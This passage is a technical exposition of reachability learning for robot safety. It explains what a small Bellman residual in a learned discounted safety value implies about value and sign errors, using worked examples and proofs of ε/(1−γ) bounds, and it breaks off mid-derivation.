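# What a small Bellman residual implies about the error of a learned safety value

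## Safety values, the discounted Bellman equation and its residual

Reachability analysis is the part of control theory that identifies the states from which a system can avoid failure forever. Some states of a drone, car or walking robot are themselves failures, such as a crash or a fall. Others are not failures yet but make failure unavoidable. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which will hit the wall whatever the driver does. They call such states doomed to fail, and they call a state persistently safe if some course of action avoids failure forever.

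The classical way to tell the two apart is to lay a grid over the state space and solve an equation at every grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that engineers have used this approach in practice only on systems with at most six dimensions. Reachability learning replaces the grid with a neural network and trains it using methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates from experience of states, actions and outcomes. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) learned safe sets this way for simulated systems of up to 18 dimensions in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same for a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom in *λ-Reachability*.

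The trained network outputs a safety value for each state, but at that scale nobody has the true values for comparison. Training instead reduces the Bellman residual, the mismatch between the two sides of the discounted Bellman equation, which the true values satisfy. It isn't obvious whether a small residual means the learned values are close to the true ones, and asking the question precisely requires some definitions.

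### The margin function and the safety value

Let s be the state of the system and a the action its controller takes. Time runs in steps, and the dynamics are deterministic, so s and a together fix the next state. The margin function ℓ(s) measures how far s is from failure. It is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. A common choice is the signed distance to the nearest obstacle, which Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, clip so that it stays between −L and L for some constant L. Everything below assumes a bounded margin of this kind. (Chen and colleagues and the survey by Ganai and colleagues use the opposite sign, with positive meaning a violation, which swaps every min and max.)

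Follow one sequence of actions from s and record the margin at each step: ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on. For safety, only the smallest of these numbers matters. The undiscounted safety value is the best that any sequence of actions can make of it:

V₁(s) = max over action sequences of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ_t

A state is safe if V₁(s) is at least zero and unsafe otherwise. V₁(s) also measures how close the best available path comes to failure.

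The worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin from the next state on, whichever is smaller, and the action affects only the second. So V₁ satisfies a Bellman equation, meaning an equation that ties the value of a state to the values of its successors:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

V₁ is not the only function that satisfies the equation. Akametalu and colleagues point out that any constant below the lowest margin does too. For example, if V is −5 everywhere and no margin is below −1, both sides equal −5. A single state is enough to show why the solution isn't unique. If the system can stay forever in a state with margin +1, the equation there is V = min{1, V}. Every number up to 1 solves it, although the correct value is 1.

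These false solutions can only underestimate V₁. If V satisfies the equation exactly and the system always takes the action with the highest next value, V never falls along the path and never exceeds the margin at any step. The starting value is therefore no higher than any margin on the path, so it is at most V₁. Castellano and colleagues prove a related result for a version in which safety is binary. Every solution identifies a region where the system can stay forever without failing, except one that classifies every state as unsafe. An exact solution of the undiscounted equation may thus be too pessimistic to be useful, but it will not classify a state as safe if failure is unavoidable from there. Trained networks, however, do not solve the equation exactly.

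On a grid, value iteration reaches the right solution by starting from V = ℓ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. After j rounds, the function gives the best achievable worst-case margin over the next j steps, and it falls towards V₁ as j grows. Akametalu and colleagues stress that this works only because the iteration starts from ℓ. That is a serious restriction for a network. It can be trained to match ℓ at the outset, but every later round adds small errors, and the undiscounted update does not generally shrink them.

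### Adding the discount

An update that shrinks errors is called a contraction. The usual distance between functions here is the sup-norm ‖V − W‖, the largest gap between V(s) and W(s) over all states s. An operator, which is a rule that turns one function into another, is a contraction if there is a number β below one such that applying the operator to any two functions leaves them at most β times as far apart as before. The undiscounted update is not a contraction, because it maps the constant functions −5 and −6 to themselves, so the gap between them stays at 1.

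Fisac and colleagues repaired this with a discount factor γ, a number below one. Their safety Bellman operator T mixes the old update with the current margin:

(TV)(s) = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over actions of V(next state)}

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) interprets 1−γ as the probability that the episode ends at the current step, in which case only the current margin counts. With probability γ the episode continues, and future margins count as well.

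The proof that T is a contraction with factor γ takes two lines. For any two functions V and W and any state s,

|(TV)(s) − (TW)(s)| = γ |min{ℓ(s), max V(next)} − min{ℓ(s), max W(next)}|

≤ γ |max V(next) − max W(next)| ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

The term (1−γ)ℓ(s) is the same for both functions and cancels. The first inequality holds because taking the minimum with a fixed number cannot increase the difference between two values. The second holds because two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference at any single action. Many papers, including *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), add a disturbance that pushes the system towards failure. In the deterministic case, this adds one more minimum inside the formula, and the same argument still holds.

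The Bellman operator is a contraction on the bounded functions under the sup-norm, which form a complete space, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem it leaves exactly one function unchanged. This fixed point is the discounted safety value V_γ. Value iteration converges to it from any starting point, since each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most γ. The guarantee weakens as γ rises. At γ = 0.99, it takes 69 rounds to guarantee halving the distance. In experiments with neural networks, Hsu and colleagues found that starting training with γ as high as 0.99 made convergence extremely slow, so they started lower and raised γ during training.

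The drawback of a low γ is that V_γ is not V₁. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe choosing γ as a balance between stability, which requires γ strictly below one, and accuracy, which requires γ close to one. Their method avoids this trade-off by fixing a finite horizon and getting its contraction from how it divides time and space. Castellano and colleagues object to discounting more strongly. They argue that it makes the safe set less accurate, and that the conservative thresholds others add to compensate do not restore a guarantee of safety for all time. They also argue that it is better to learn directly from the undiscounted equation, using some states already known to be safe.

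### What the discounted value measures

V_γ came out of the last step as a fixed point, which tells one little about the number it assigns to a particular state. A rearrangement helps. Moving (1−γ)ℓ(s) inside the minimum gives

(TV)(s) = min{ℓ(s), (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ max over actions of V(next state)}

because (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γℓ(s) is just ℓ(s). Now fix a sequence of actions and write J₀ for the value of following it from the start, J₁ for the value from the next state on, and so forth. Then J₀ is the smaller of ℓ₀ and (1−γ)ℓ₀ + γJ₁. Put in the same expression for J₁, and J₀ becomes the smallest of three numbers:

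ℓ₀

(1−γ)ℓ₀ + γℓ₁

(1−γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁) + γ²J₂

Each further substitution splits the last entry in two in the same way. Since margins are bounded and γ^t goes to zero, the leftover term vanishes in the limit. The best sequence of actions then gives V_γ, because the right-hand side only rises when the value from the next state rises, so maximising over the whole sequence comes to the same thing as maximising one step at a time. The result is the stopping formula:

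V_γ(s) = max over action sequences of min over t ≥ 0 of [(1−γ) Σ_{k<t} γ^k ℓ_k + γ^t ℓ_t]

(Strictly, the min is an infimum, which the path may approach without reaching.) In Hsu and colleagues' reading, the episode ends with probability 1−γ at each step, and the payoff is the margin at the state where it ends. An opponent who wants a low payoff may also end the episode at a time t of its choosing. The bracket is the expected payoff, and since its weights are positive and add up to one, it is a weighted average of the margins up to time t.

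The stopping formula is a trajectory-level objective, and the update is exactly its Bellman equation. In *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026) write that Fisac and colleagues insert the discount into the update ad hoc, "not derived from a trajectory level objective". That may be right as an account of how the update was originally obtained. A better criticism is that the objective is an average, so comfortable margins early on can make up for a failure later, which a safety value should not allow.

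The simplest system in which this happens will serve as a running example. In the countdown chain the controller has no choices. The margin is +1 for k steps, and then the system enters a failure state with margin −1 and stays there. Every state of the chain is doomed, so V₁ = −1 throughout. For V_γ, use the stopping formula. Stopping before step k gives an average of ones, which is 1. Stopping at step k gives (1−γ^k) − γ^k, and stopping later gives the same, since every further margin is also −1. So

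V_γ = 1 − 2γ^k

With k = 50 steps to go and γ = 0.99, γ^k is about 0.605 and V_γ is about −0.21, while the true worst margin, V₁, is −1. This gap between V_γ and V₁ is the discount bias, and it remains even when the discounted Bellman equation is solved exactly. V_γ still has the correct sign at k = 50, but its sign is wrong from k = 69 on.

Other ways of discounting have other defects. Akametalu and colleagues subtract the upper limit L from the margins along the path, so that they are never positive, and then discount them. Their value is the best achievable minimum of L + γ^t(ℓ_t − L), with γ = exp(−κΔt) for a discount rate κ and a time step Δt. On the countdown chain with L = 1 this is again 1 − 2γ^k. In general their value is never below V_γ for the same γ, because the bracket in the stopping formula for V_γ contains the same final term plus earlier shifted margins, which can only lower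 the total. Since V_γ is never below the true value V₁, V_γ, which is Fisac and colleagues' version, is at least as close to V₁.

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, leave out the shift. They multiply the margin by the discount, which is positive and so cannot change its sign, and their fixed point therefore has the right sign everywhere. They derive this for reaching a target and note that avoiding one works the same way. On the countdown chain the value would be −γ^k, which is negative for every k. But over an infinite horizon the discount also reduces the value of every state that can stay safe forever to exactly zero. At γ = 0.99, a doomed state 500 steps from failure would have a value of about −0.007, compared with zero for a safe state. The exact solution separates the two, but a trained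 network might well not, so errors in the learned solution matter as well as the choice of equation.

### Residual, value error and sign error

Write V̂ for the learned value, the function that the trained network computes. It is also known as the safety critic. Its Bellman residual at a state is

e(s) = V̂(s) − (TV̂)(s)

If e(s) is zero at every state, V̂ is a fixed point of T, and as T has only one, V̂ = V_γ. The value error is V̂ minus the true value, and here one has to say which true value. The error against V₁ is the one that matters for safety, and it has two parts:

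V̂ − V₁ = (V̂ − V_γ) + (V_γ − V₁)

The residual relates only to the first part of the error. The second part is the discount bias, which further training at the same γ does not remove.

A sign error is a disagreement between V̂ and V₁ about whether a state is safe. It is optimistic if V̂ is at least zero at an unsafe state, and pessimistic if V̂ is negative at a safe one. A value error need not cause a sign error. If V₁ is 3 and V̂ is 2, the value is off by a third, but the state is still correctly classified as safe. Near the boundary of the safe set, where V₁ is close to zero, even a tiny value error can cause a sign error.

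Most uses of a safety value depend on whether it classifies a state as safe or unsafe. Ganai and colleagues describe a family of controllers that let a task-driven policy act while the safety value stays on the safe side of a threshold, and otherwise switch to a backup policy. Chen and colleagues turned their humanoid's headlight red as soon as the learned value indicated that the robot's policy would no longer avoid a fall or collision. In a system with a backup policy, the two sign errors have very different consequences. A pessimistic error makes the backup policy take over unnecessarily, which wastes time and may keep the robot out of places where it could safely work. An optimistic error leaves the backup policy idle while the system passes the last state from which it could have recovered. Lee and colleagues guard against optimistic errors in training by computing two estimates of each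 target value and keeping the lower.

Optimistic errors are not rare in practice. Hsu and colleagues trained networks on reach-avoid tasks, in which a system must reach a target without failing on the way. They then compared the sign of the learned value with the outcome of running the learned policy.

| Task in Hsu and colleagues' experiments | Predicted success, policy failed | Predicted failure, policy succeeded |
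|---|---|---|
| Simple car model, high turning rate | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Simple car model, low turning rate | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Lunar lander, 6 dimensions | 20% | 4% |
| Attack-defence game, 6 dimensions | 23.3% | 6.7% |

These are not quite sign errors as defined above, because the comparison is with what the learned policy achieved, not with the best that any policy could do. Some of the false successes may be states that a better policy would have survived. Still, false successes are the more dangerous mistake, and they are the more common one in every row. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for the reach-avoid equation, discounting by itself errs only on the cautious side. Discounting therefore cannot cause the false successes, which leaves errors in the learned value and the learned policy as possible causes. Hsu and colleagues also note that the safety-only equation, the one with T, lacks this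 guarantee, as the countdown chain confirms.

For a system with a simulator and a short list of actions, computing the residual at a given state takes little computation. It requires the margin and the network's output at that state, and the network's output at the next state for each action. Computing the value error requires V_γ or V₁, which the network was supposed to supply. Even for a fixed policy, the true value is hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues scored their networks against the worst margin seen in finite recordings, assuming that a robot still safe at the end of a recording would stay safe, and they acknowledge that the resulting labels may be biased.

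A small residual at a single state does not imply a small value error there. In the earlier countdown chain with γ = 0.99, suppose the network gives 0.05 with 50 steps to go and 0.04 with 49. The right-hand side of the equation at the first state is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0496, so the residual there is 0.0004. Yet V_γ at that state is −0.21 and V₁ is −1, so the network is off by 0.26 from one and 1.05 from the other, and it classifies a state that leads to failure as safe. The residual is tiny because it compares the network's output with its own output one step later, and both are wrong by about the same amount. If the network is right at the failure state, the residual must be nonzero somewhere in between, but it may be very small at each of many states. The remaining question is what a residual that is small at every state, or only on average, implies about the value error and whether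 the sign is correct.

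## What the training loss measures

Theorems about value error assume a bound on the Bellman residual e(s) at every state. Training runs log a loss, which matches this bound only under conditions that safety critics rarely meet. Even when the loss is zero, the residual can be almost as large as the margins allow.

Most safety critics take an action as well as a state. Write Q(s,a) for the output, an estimate of the value of taking action a now and the best actions afterwards, so that V̂(s) is the largest Q(s,a) over all actions. The training data consist of transitions, each made up of a state s, the action a taken there and the next state s′. For each transition the training program computes a target

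y = (1−γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)}

and the TD error Q(s,a) − y. The loss is the average squared TD error over a batch of transitions.

If the dynamics are deterministic, the maximum is exact and the same network appears on both sides, the TD error is the residual for that state and action. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) chose a deterministic simulator partly for this reason in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. The maximum of Q(s,a) over a is V̂(s), and the maximum of y over a is (TV̂)(s). By the inequality for maxima in the contraction proof, |e(s)| is therefore at most the largest absolute TD error over the actions at s, but a recorded transition covers only one of those actions.

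"TD error" also has a second meaning. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, distinguish the target minus the prediction from the change that an update makes to a prediction, divided by the learning rate. The two are equal in a lookup table. In a linear model with one transition per update, the change-based error equals the target-minus-prediction error times the squared length of the feature vector. Batches and nonlinear layers make the two differ more. Only the target-minus-prediction error relates to the residual, so small changes in the critic's predictions don't show that the residual is small.

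### The frozen target

In deep Q-learning, the target usually comes from a target network V̄, an older or slowly updated copy of the critic V̂ that stays fixed while training adjusts V̂. The loss then compares V̂ with TV̄, whereas the residual compares V̂ with TV̂. Fujimoto and colleagues describe training with a frozen target as applying the Bellman operator, not as minimising the residual.

The countdown chain shows how much the two can differ. Suppose γ = 0.99, V̄ initially equals the margin, and V̂ fits the targets perfectly, so V̂ = TV̄.

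| Steps to failure | V̄ | V̂ = TV̄ | TV̂ | Error in the loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss is zero at every state, but the residual two steps from failure is 1.96, and no two values on this chain can differ by more than 2. Copying V̂ into V̄ and fitting again moves this residual one step farther from failure. After j perfect rounds, it is j+1 steps from failure and equals 2γ^(j+1), which is still 1.20 after 50 rounds. It disappears only after enough rounds to cover the whole chain.

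In some cases, more rounds of training do not reduce the Bellman residual. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, where the first leads to the second and the data contain only that transition. Each round fits the first state's value perfectly to the second state's value from the previous round. The data do not constrain the second state's value, so it can change arbitrarily between rounds, and the residual at the first state may never shrink. They present the example to correct a "popular folklore belief" that iterative methods control the Bellman error. When the data cover all the relevant states, the residual does shrink, but only because the values approach the true ones.

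A bound on the residual does follow from the frozen-target error, provided one also knows how far apart the two networks are. Add and subtract TV̄ in the definition of e(s) and use the contraction property:

|e(s)| ≤ |V̂(s) − (TV̄)(s)| + γ‖V̂ − V̄‖

In the table, the first term is zero and the second is 0.99 × 1.98, which accounts for the whole residual. The gap is usually smaller than this because many training programs update the target network a little at every step. Hsu and colleagues moved its weights 1% of the way towards the critic's each time, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, moved them 0.5%, so the target network trails the critic by roughly 100 and 200 updates respectively. But ‖V̂ − V̄‖ is a maximum over all states, and measuring it is no easier than computing the residual directly with V̂ on both sides.

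Target networks are still worth using. Fujimoto and colleagues trained networks to predict ordinary sums of rewards, some with a frozen target and some by minimising the residual directly. On a simulated running robot, with moderately noisy data, the frozen-target networks ended with a mean squared residual of about 2,442, against 0.70 for the others, but their normalised value error was lower, at 0.12 against 0.47. The frozen-target loss was therefore better to minimise, but it was not a better measure of accuracy. Across networks trained with frozen targets, it correlated with the value error only about as well as the residual did.

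### Random transitions

If the same state and action can lead to different next states, the target y is itself random. Let ȳ be its mean, and split the TD error into Q(s,a) − ȳ, which is fixed, and ȳ − y, which averages to zero. Squaring the sum produces two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because one of its factors is fixed, so

E[(Q(s,a) − y)²] = (Q(s,a) − ȳ)² + Var(y)

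The expected TD error is Q(s,a) − ȳ, which *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) states as a lemma. Squaring the error before taking the expectation adds a variance term because, as *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) puts it, "expectation and square do not commute". For ordinary rewards, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives this term as γ² times the variance of the next state's value, where γ is the discount factor. For a safety value, the term is γ² times the variance of min{ℓ(s), V̂(s′)}, which is no larger because capping a random quantity cannot increase its variance.

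Suppose a state has margin 1 and its successor has value 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the mean target is 0.802. A network that outputs 0.802 for this state has zero Bellman residual, but its expected squared TD error is 0.35. If the dynamics were deterministic, the same squared error would mean that the output was off from the target by 0.59.

With a frozen target, the variance distorts the measurement but does not harm training, because it does not depend on the network being fitted and the best fit is still ȳ. If training adjusts both sides, however, it can also lower the loss by making the values of the possible next states more alike, which makes safe and doomed states harder to tell apart.

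The standard remedy for this double-sampling problem is to draw a second, independent next state from the same state and action and multiply the two TD errors, whose product averages to (Q(s,a) − ȳ)². Xie and Jiang call this unrealistic without a simulator, since a real robot cannot return to exactly the same state. One algorithm they analyse uses only recorded data, fitting a second function to the same targets and subtracting that function's remaining loss from Q's loss. The remaining loss estimates the variance if the second function is flexible enough.

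When transitions are random, safety targets built from single transitions can average to something other than the Bellman operator's output, which does not happen with ordinary rewards. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* averages over next states before taking the minimum with the margin, giving min{ℓ(s), E[V̂(s′)]}. A single transition gives the target min{ℓ(s), V̂(s′)}, and these targets average to E[min{ℓ(s), V̂(s′)}]. If the margin is 0 and the next value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the operator's output is 0 and the average target is −0.5. The average target is never higher than the operator's output, and the two are equal only if all possible next values lie on the same side of ℓ(s). The paper's convergence proof assumes that they are equal. A critic trained on single-transition targets will tend towards lower values than the operator's fixed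 point. Lower values are more cautious, but the residual under the paper's operator will not be zero, however long the training.

### Actions supplied by a network

The target contains a maximum over actions. A program can try every action when there are only three or four, but a robot with continuous motor commands has infinitely many. *FAITH* (2026) replaces the maximum in a common way, using a second network, called a backup actor, to propose an action for the next state. The target then contains Q(s′,π(s′)), where π(s′) is the proposed action.

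The actor's proposed action cannot have a higher value than the best action, so using it in place of the best action never raises the target and lowers it by at most γ times the difference between the two values. Suppose the margin is 1, the best next action has value 0.6, and the actor proposes one with value 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the actor's target is 0.109 and the exact target is 0.604. A critic that outputs 0.109 therefore has a TD error of zero but a Bellman residual of −0.495.

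If the actor-based TD error is zero for every state and action, the critic has solved the Bellman equation of the actor's policy. The unique solution of that equation lies at or below the optimal one, so a poor actor leads to a pessimistic critic. An engineer may want this if the same actor will serve as the backup policy, since the optimal policy is not available. But a bound on the distance to V_γ requires the residual computed with the true maximum over actions. *FAITH* describes its critic as "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate", citing both discounting and approximation errors.

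Gaps can also arise without an actor. In the algorithm that Hsu and colleagues used, the critic picks the next action and the target network evaluates it, so the target need not be the maximum of either network. Kim and Kim train a critic that takes only the state as input, on data whose actions are often not the best. Their loss therefore includes a correction for how much lower the recorded action's value is than the best action's. They compute the correction from slowly updated copies of their networks, and any error in it directly affects the target.

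If the equation includes a disturbance, a learned adversary may replace the minimum over disturbances. An adversary that misses the worst disturbance makes the target too high, while the actor's mistakes make it too low. The two errors can therefore cancel in the loss, and neither the size nor the sign of the remaining error is clear. *A Unified Bellman Operator* claims that the safe set of a fixed controller and adversary lies inside the true safe set. This holds if the adversary is the worst one for that controller, but with a weaker adversary, unsafe states can look safe.

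A learned opponent can be quite weak. Hsu and colleagues took starting states in their attack-defence game from which the learned attacker beat the learned defender, then replaced the defender with a search over 3^10 fixed action sequences. In 33% of those states, the search found a sequence that defeated the attacker. Their program computed targets by trying every pair of actions, not by using a separate adversary network, so the fault lay in the learned values. A separate network would add errors of its own.

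### A discount factor that changes during training

Hsu and colleagues raised γ during training, starting at 0.8 and halving 1−γ at regular intervals until γ reached 0.999999. Kim and Kim lowered the discount rate κ from 0.1/Δt to 0.0001/Δt, which raises γ from about 0.905 to 0.9999. Each change in γ changes the Bellman equation, so the loss curve from such a run combines errors in many different equations. The early equations are easier to satisfy because at γ = 0.8 the current margin makes up a fifth of the target.

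Let m(s) be the highest value of V̂ that any action reaches at the next step. The backup is then

(TV̂)(s) = ℓ(s) − γ max{0, ℓ(s) − m(s)}

so raising γ with the network unchanged increases e(s) by the rise in γ times max{0, ℓ(s) − m(s)}. The increase is largest where the next step brings a steep loss of value. Take a critic that solves the countdown chain exactly at γ = 0.8. One step from failure its value is −0.6, and its residual is zero. At γ = 0.99 the backup there is −0.98 and the residual is 0.38. Recomputing it takes no new data, because the margin and the next state do not depend on γ.

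### Computing the residual itself

The loss is also an average over batches drawn from replay data, a store of past transitions. Hsu and colleagues kept 10,000 or 50,000 transitions, and Kim and Kim drew batches of 256. An average can be small while the error at a few states is large, and the store covers only states that the system visited. Kim and Kim end an episode at the first violation, for example, so their data contain no transitions that start after a failure. Their filter is also active during data collection, so a more effective filter leaves fewer close calls in the data.

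The residual that the theorems need requires a separate computation after training:

1. Fix the trained critic and use it on both sides of the equation, with no target network. Set γ to the value at which the bound is to hold.
2. Choose states throughout the region of interest, including states near failure that the replay data may lack.
3. At each state, simulate one step for every action and take the highest next value. If actions are continuous, search over them and remember that a search can miss the maximum. If there is an adversary, search for the worst disturbance too, instead of trusting the learned one.
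4. If transitions are random, simulate many next states for each action and average in the order that the operator prescribes, before subtracting or squaring anything.
5. Subtract the backup from V̂(s), keep the sign, and record the largest absolute value over all the states. This is a lower estimate of ε, because the residual may be larger at states between the ones tested. Turning it into a true bound requires a limit on how fast the residual can change from one state to the next.

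## From a residual bound at every state to a value error bound

If the residual of a trained critic lies between −ε and ε at every state, its values lie within ε/(1−γ) of V_γ. At γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1−γ) is 100, so a residual of 0.001 guarantees a value error of at most 0.1. The proof relies on premises that a practical check can easily violate. The bound is also the same for optimistic and pessimistic errors, although the safety equation limits optimistic errors much more.

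### The general bound

V_γ is the fixed point of T, so V_γ = TV_γ. Adding and subtracting TV̂ splits the value error into two parts:

V̂ − V_γ = (V̂ − TV̂) + (TV̂ − TV_γ)

V̂ − TV̂ is the residual, whose size is at most ε. TV̂ − TV_γ is at most γ‖V̂ − V_γ‖, because T is a contraction with factor γ. Therefore

‖V̂ − V_γ‖ ≤ ε + γ‖V̂ − V_γ‖

Moving the last term to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives

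‖V̂ − V_γ‖ ≤ ε/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum of a geometric series. The error at a state is at most the residual there plus γ times the error one step later, and the same bound applies at each later step. If the residual is at most ε at every state, the error is therefore at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) gives this proof for a different value function, a discounted sum of costs that are zero outside a target set. The proof uses only the fact that the operator is a contraction, so it also works for T. Bounds of this type are much older than reachability learning. *On error bounds for successive approximation methods* (1976) generalised and strengthened bounds that McQueen and Denardo had given for dynamic programming.

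The same factor appears when a critic exactly solves a slightly wrong equation. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned safety values from recordings of extreme driving, which supply only an approximation T̂ of the safety operator T. If T̂ and T never differ by more than ε, their fixed points differ by at most ε/(1−γ). This follows from the theorem because the fixed point of T̂ has a residual of at most ε under T. El-Hajj and colleagues use a similar argument for an approximation with a finite set of actions and numerically simulated motion. Their version has a weaker condition, requiring T̂ and T to be close only at the true value function, but checking this directly would require knowing that function.

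A road test by Jiang and colleagues illustrates how small ε may have to be. They drove a car around an obstacle on a slippery surface at about 15 metres per second. In the sign convention used here, the lowest learned safety value during the manoeuvre was 0.031 with their controller and 0.022 with the baseline. If γ were 0.99, the theorem would guarantee that V_γ stayed positive only for residuals below 0.00031 with their controller and 0.00022 with the baseline.

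### What goes wrong without the premises

The proof assumes that V̂ is bounded, since otherwise ‖V̂ − V_γ‖ could be infinite and the subtraction would be undefined. A standard network is bounded on a bounded set of states.

The residual must be small at every state. In the countdown chain, let V̂ be −1 at the failure state and +1 everywhere else. The residual is 1.98 one step from failure and zero at all other states. Yet V̂ classifies every state before the failure as safe, even though they all lead to failure. A test that skipped the state one step from failure would find no residual.

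The backup must also use the true maximum over actions. Take a state with margin 1 where the system can either stay or move to an absorbing failure state with margin −1. Staying is safe, so V_γ = 1. Suppose the search over actions finds only the fatal one, and the network has learned the resulting target exactly:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98

The computed residual is zero, but the value error is −1.98. Staying gives the correct maximum, so the correct backup is 0.01 + 0.99 × (−0.98) = −0.9602 and the correct residual is −0.0198. The value error is exactly 100 times this residual, so the example also shows that no factor smaller than 1/(1−γ) works in general.

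Missing the best action can only lower the computed backup. This can hide a pessimistic error, as it did here, but not an optimistic one, because if the learned value exceeds the computed backup by at most ε, it also exceeds the true backup by at most ε. Missing the worst disturbance raises the computed backup and can hide an optimistic error. An engineer with limited computing time should therefore search harder over disturbances than over actions, at least if the aim is to avoid classifying unsafe states as safe.

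When γ is close to 1, a small error in finding the highest next value can add a much larger amount to the bound on the value error. If the search always comes within δ of that maximum, the residual can be off by as much as γδ, which adds γδ/(1−γ) to the bound. At γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.001 adds 0.099. The textbook chapter *Abstract DP* similarly obtains a policy within ε of the optimum by choosing actions within (1−α)ε of the best, where α is the contraction factor. This tighter tolerance applies even though the actions are evaluated using the true optimal values.

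When there is no formula for the best action, Solanki and colleagues suggest requiring the equation to hold approximately for every action, not just the best one. This test is sound but can be very conservative. In the example with the fatal action, even the correct values fail it by 1.98, because the fatal action gives a backup of −0.98 at a state whose value is 1. Shorter time steps reduce the problem because no single action moves the system far, but at a fixed discount rate they also bring γ closer to one.

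The theorem also holds on part of the state space if no action can take the system out of that region in one step. Solanki and colleagues assume this explicitly. Without this assumption, the backup near the edge depends on unchecked values outside the region. Suppose a test of the countdown chain covers only the states before failure, and V̂ is +1 everywhere, including at the failure state. Every residual in the test is then zero, even though V̂ has the wrong sign at every tested state. This could easily happen in practice when training data stop at the first violation, because the tester then has no reason to check the states beyond it.

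Solanki and colleagues' worked example does not satisfy the assumption. They consider an object whose controller sets its acceleration between −1 and 1, and check the box of positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5. At position 2.5 with a positive velocity, the object leaves the box whatever the controller does. For this example, they bound the residual of a continuous-time equation instead of the Bellman residual, using a theorem stated without this assumption. But the true value near the edge can still depend on what happens outside the box, which a small residual inside does not constrain. They also compared the network with a numerical solution and found differences of around 0.01, mostly near the edge and where the best action switches. Because they computed the numerical solution on the same box, the comparison is weak evidence about effects from outside it.

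One remedy is to treat leaving the region as a failure by giving every state outside it the lowest possible margin and value. This can only lower the true values inside the region, so any bound on optimistic error in the modified problem also holds in the original. However, some safe states near the edge may look unsafe.

### A bound for optimistic errors alone

Only positive residuals can cause V̂ to exceed V_γ. If the residual V̂ − TV̂ is at most ε at every state, then V̂ − V_γ is at most ε/(1−γ) at every state, even if the residual is very negative at some states.

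The proof uses monotonicity: raising V at some states cannot lower TV at any state, because both max and min preserve order. It also uses the fact that lowering V everywhere by a constant c lowers TV by at most γc. Let c = ε/(1−γ), so that ε + γc = c, and let U = V̂ − c. Then

TU ≥ TV̂ − γc ≥ V̂ − ε − γc = V̂ − c = U

So U ≤ TU. By monotonicity, applying T to both sides gives TU ≤ T²U, and repeating this gives

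U ≤ TU ≤ T²U ≤ T³U ≤ …

This sequence is value iteration starting from U, and it converges to V_γ. Hence U ≤ V_γ, which means V̂ ≤ V_γ + ε/(1−γ).

*Accelerating Value Iteration with Anchoring* (2023) uses the same rising sequence for ordinary rewards. *Sharper Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the argument with the inequalities reversed, so a function that is at least its own backup everywhere must be at least the optimal value. Applied to T, this reversed argument shows that if every residual is at least −ε, the pessimistic error is at most ε/(1−γ).

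An engineer who cares only about optimistic error can therefore ignore negative residuals, but the resulting guarantee may be useless. A critic that outputs the lowest possible margin at every state has no positive residuals and makes no optimistic errors, but it classifies every state as unsafe. Only the lower limit on the residual rules out such a critic. Keeping V̂ close to or below V_γ also does not guarantee that V̂ has the right sign, because V_γ can itself be positive at a doomed state.

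### Why optimistic errors are smaller

Take a state with margin 1 where the system stays forever, so that V_γ = 1. If the residual there is −ε and the network's value is below 1, the value satisfies

V̂ = (1−γ) + γV̂ − ε

which gives V̂ = 1 − ε/(1−γ). The pessimistic error is the largest that the theorem permits. At γ = 0.99, a residual of −0.011 produces V̂ = −0.1, and the network classifies a permanently safe state as unsafe.

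If the residual is +ε instead, the solution is V̂ = 1 + ε, because the minimum with the margin reduces the next value to 1 before the residual is added. This optimistic error is ε, a hundredth of the pessimistic one. The pessimistic error is larger because a value that is too low lowers its own backup, which lowers the value further.

For systems that move, the size of an optimistic error depends on a path. Start at a state s₀ and always take the action with the highest V̂ at the next state. Call this the greedy path, and write ℓ_i, e_i and V̂_i for the margin, the residual and the learned value at step i. Since V̂ = TV̂ + e, the rearranged form of T gives

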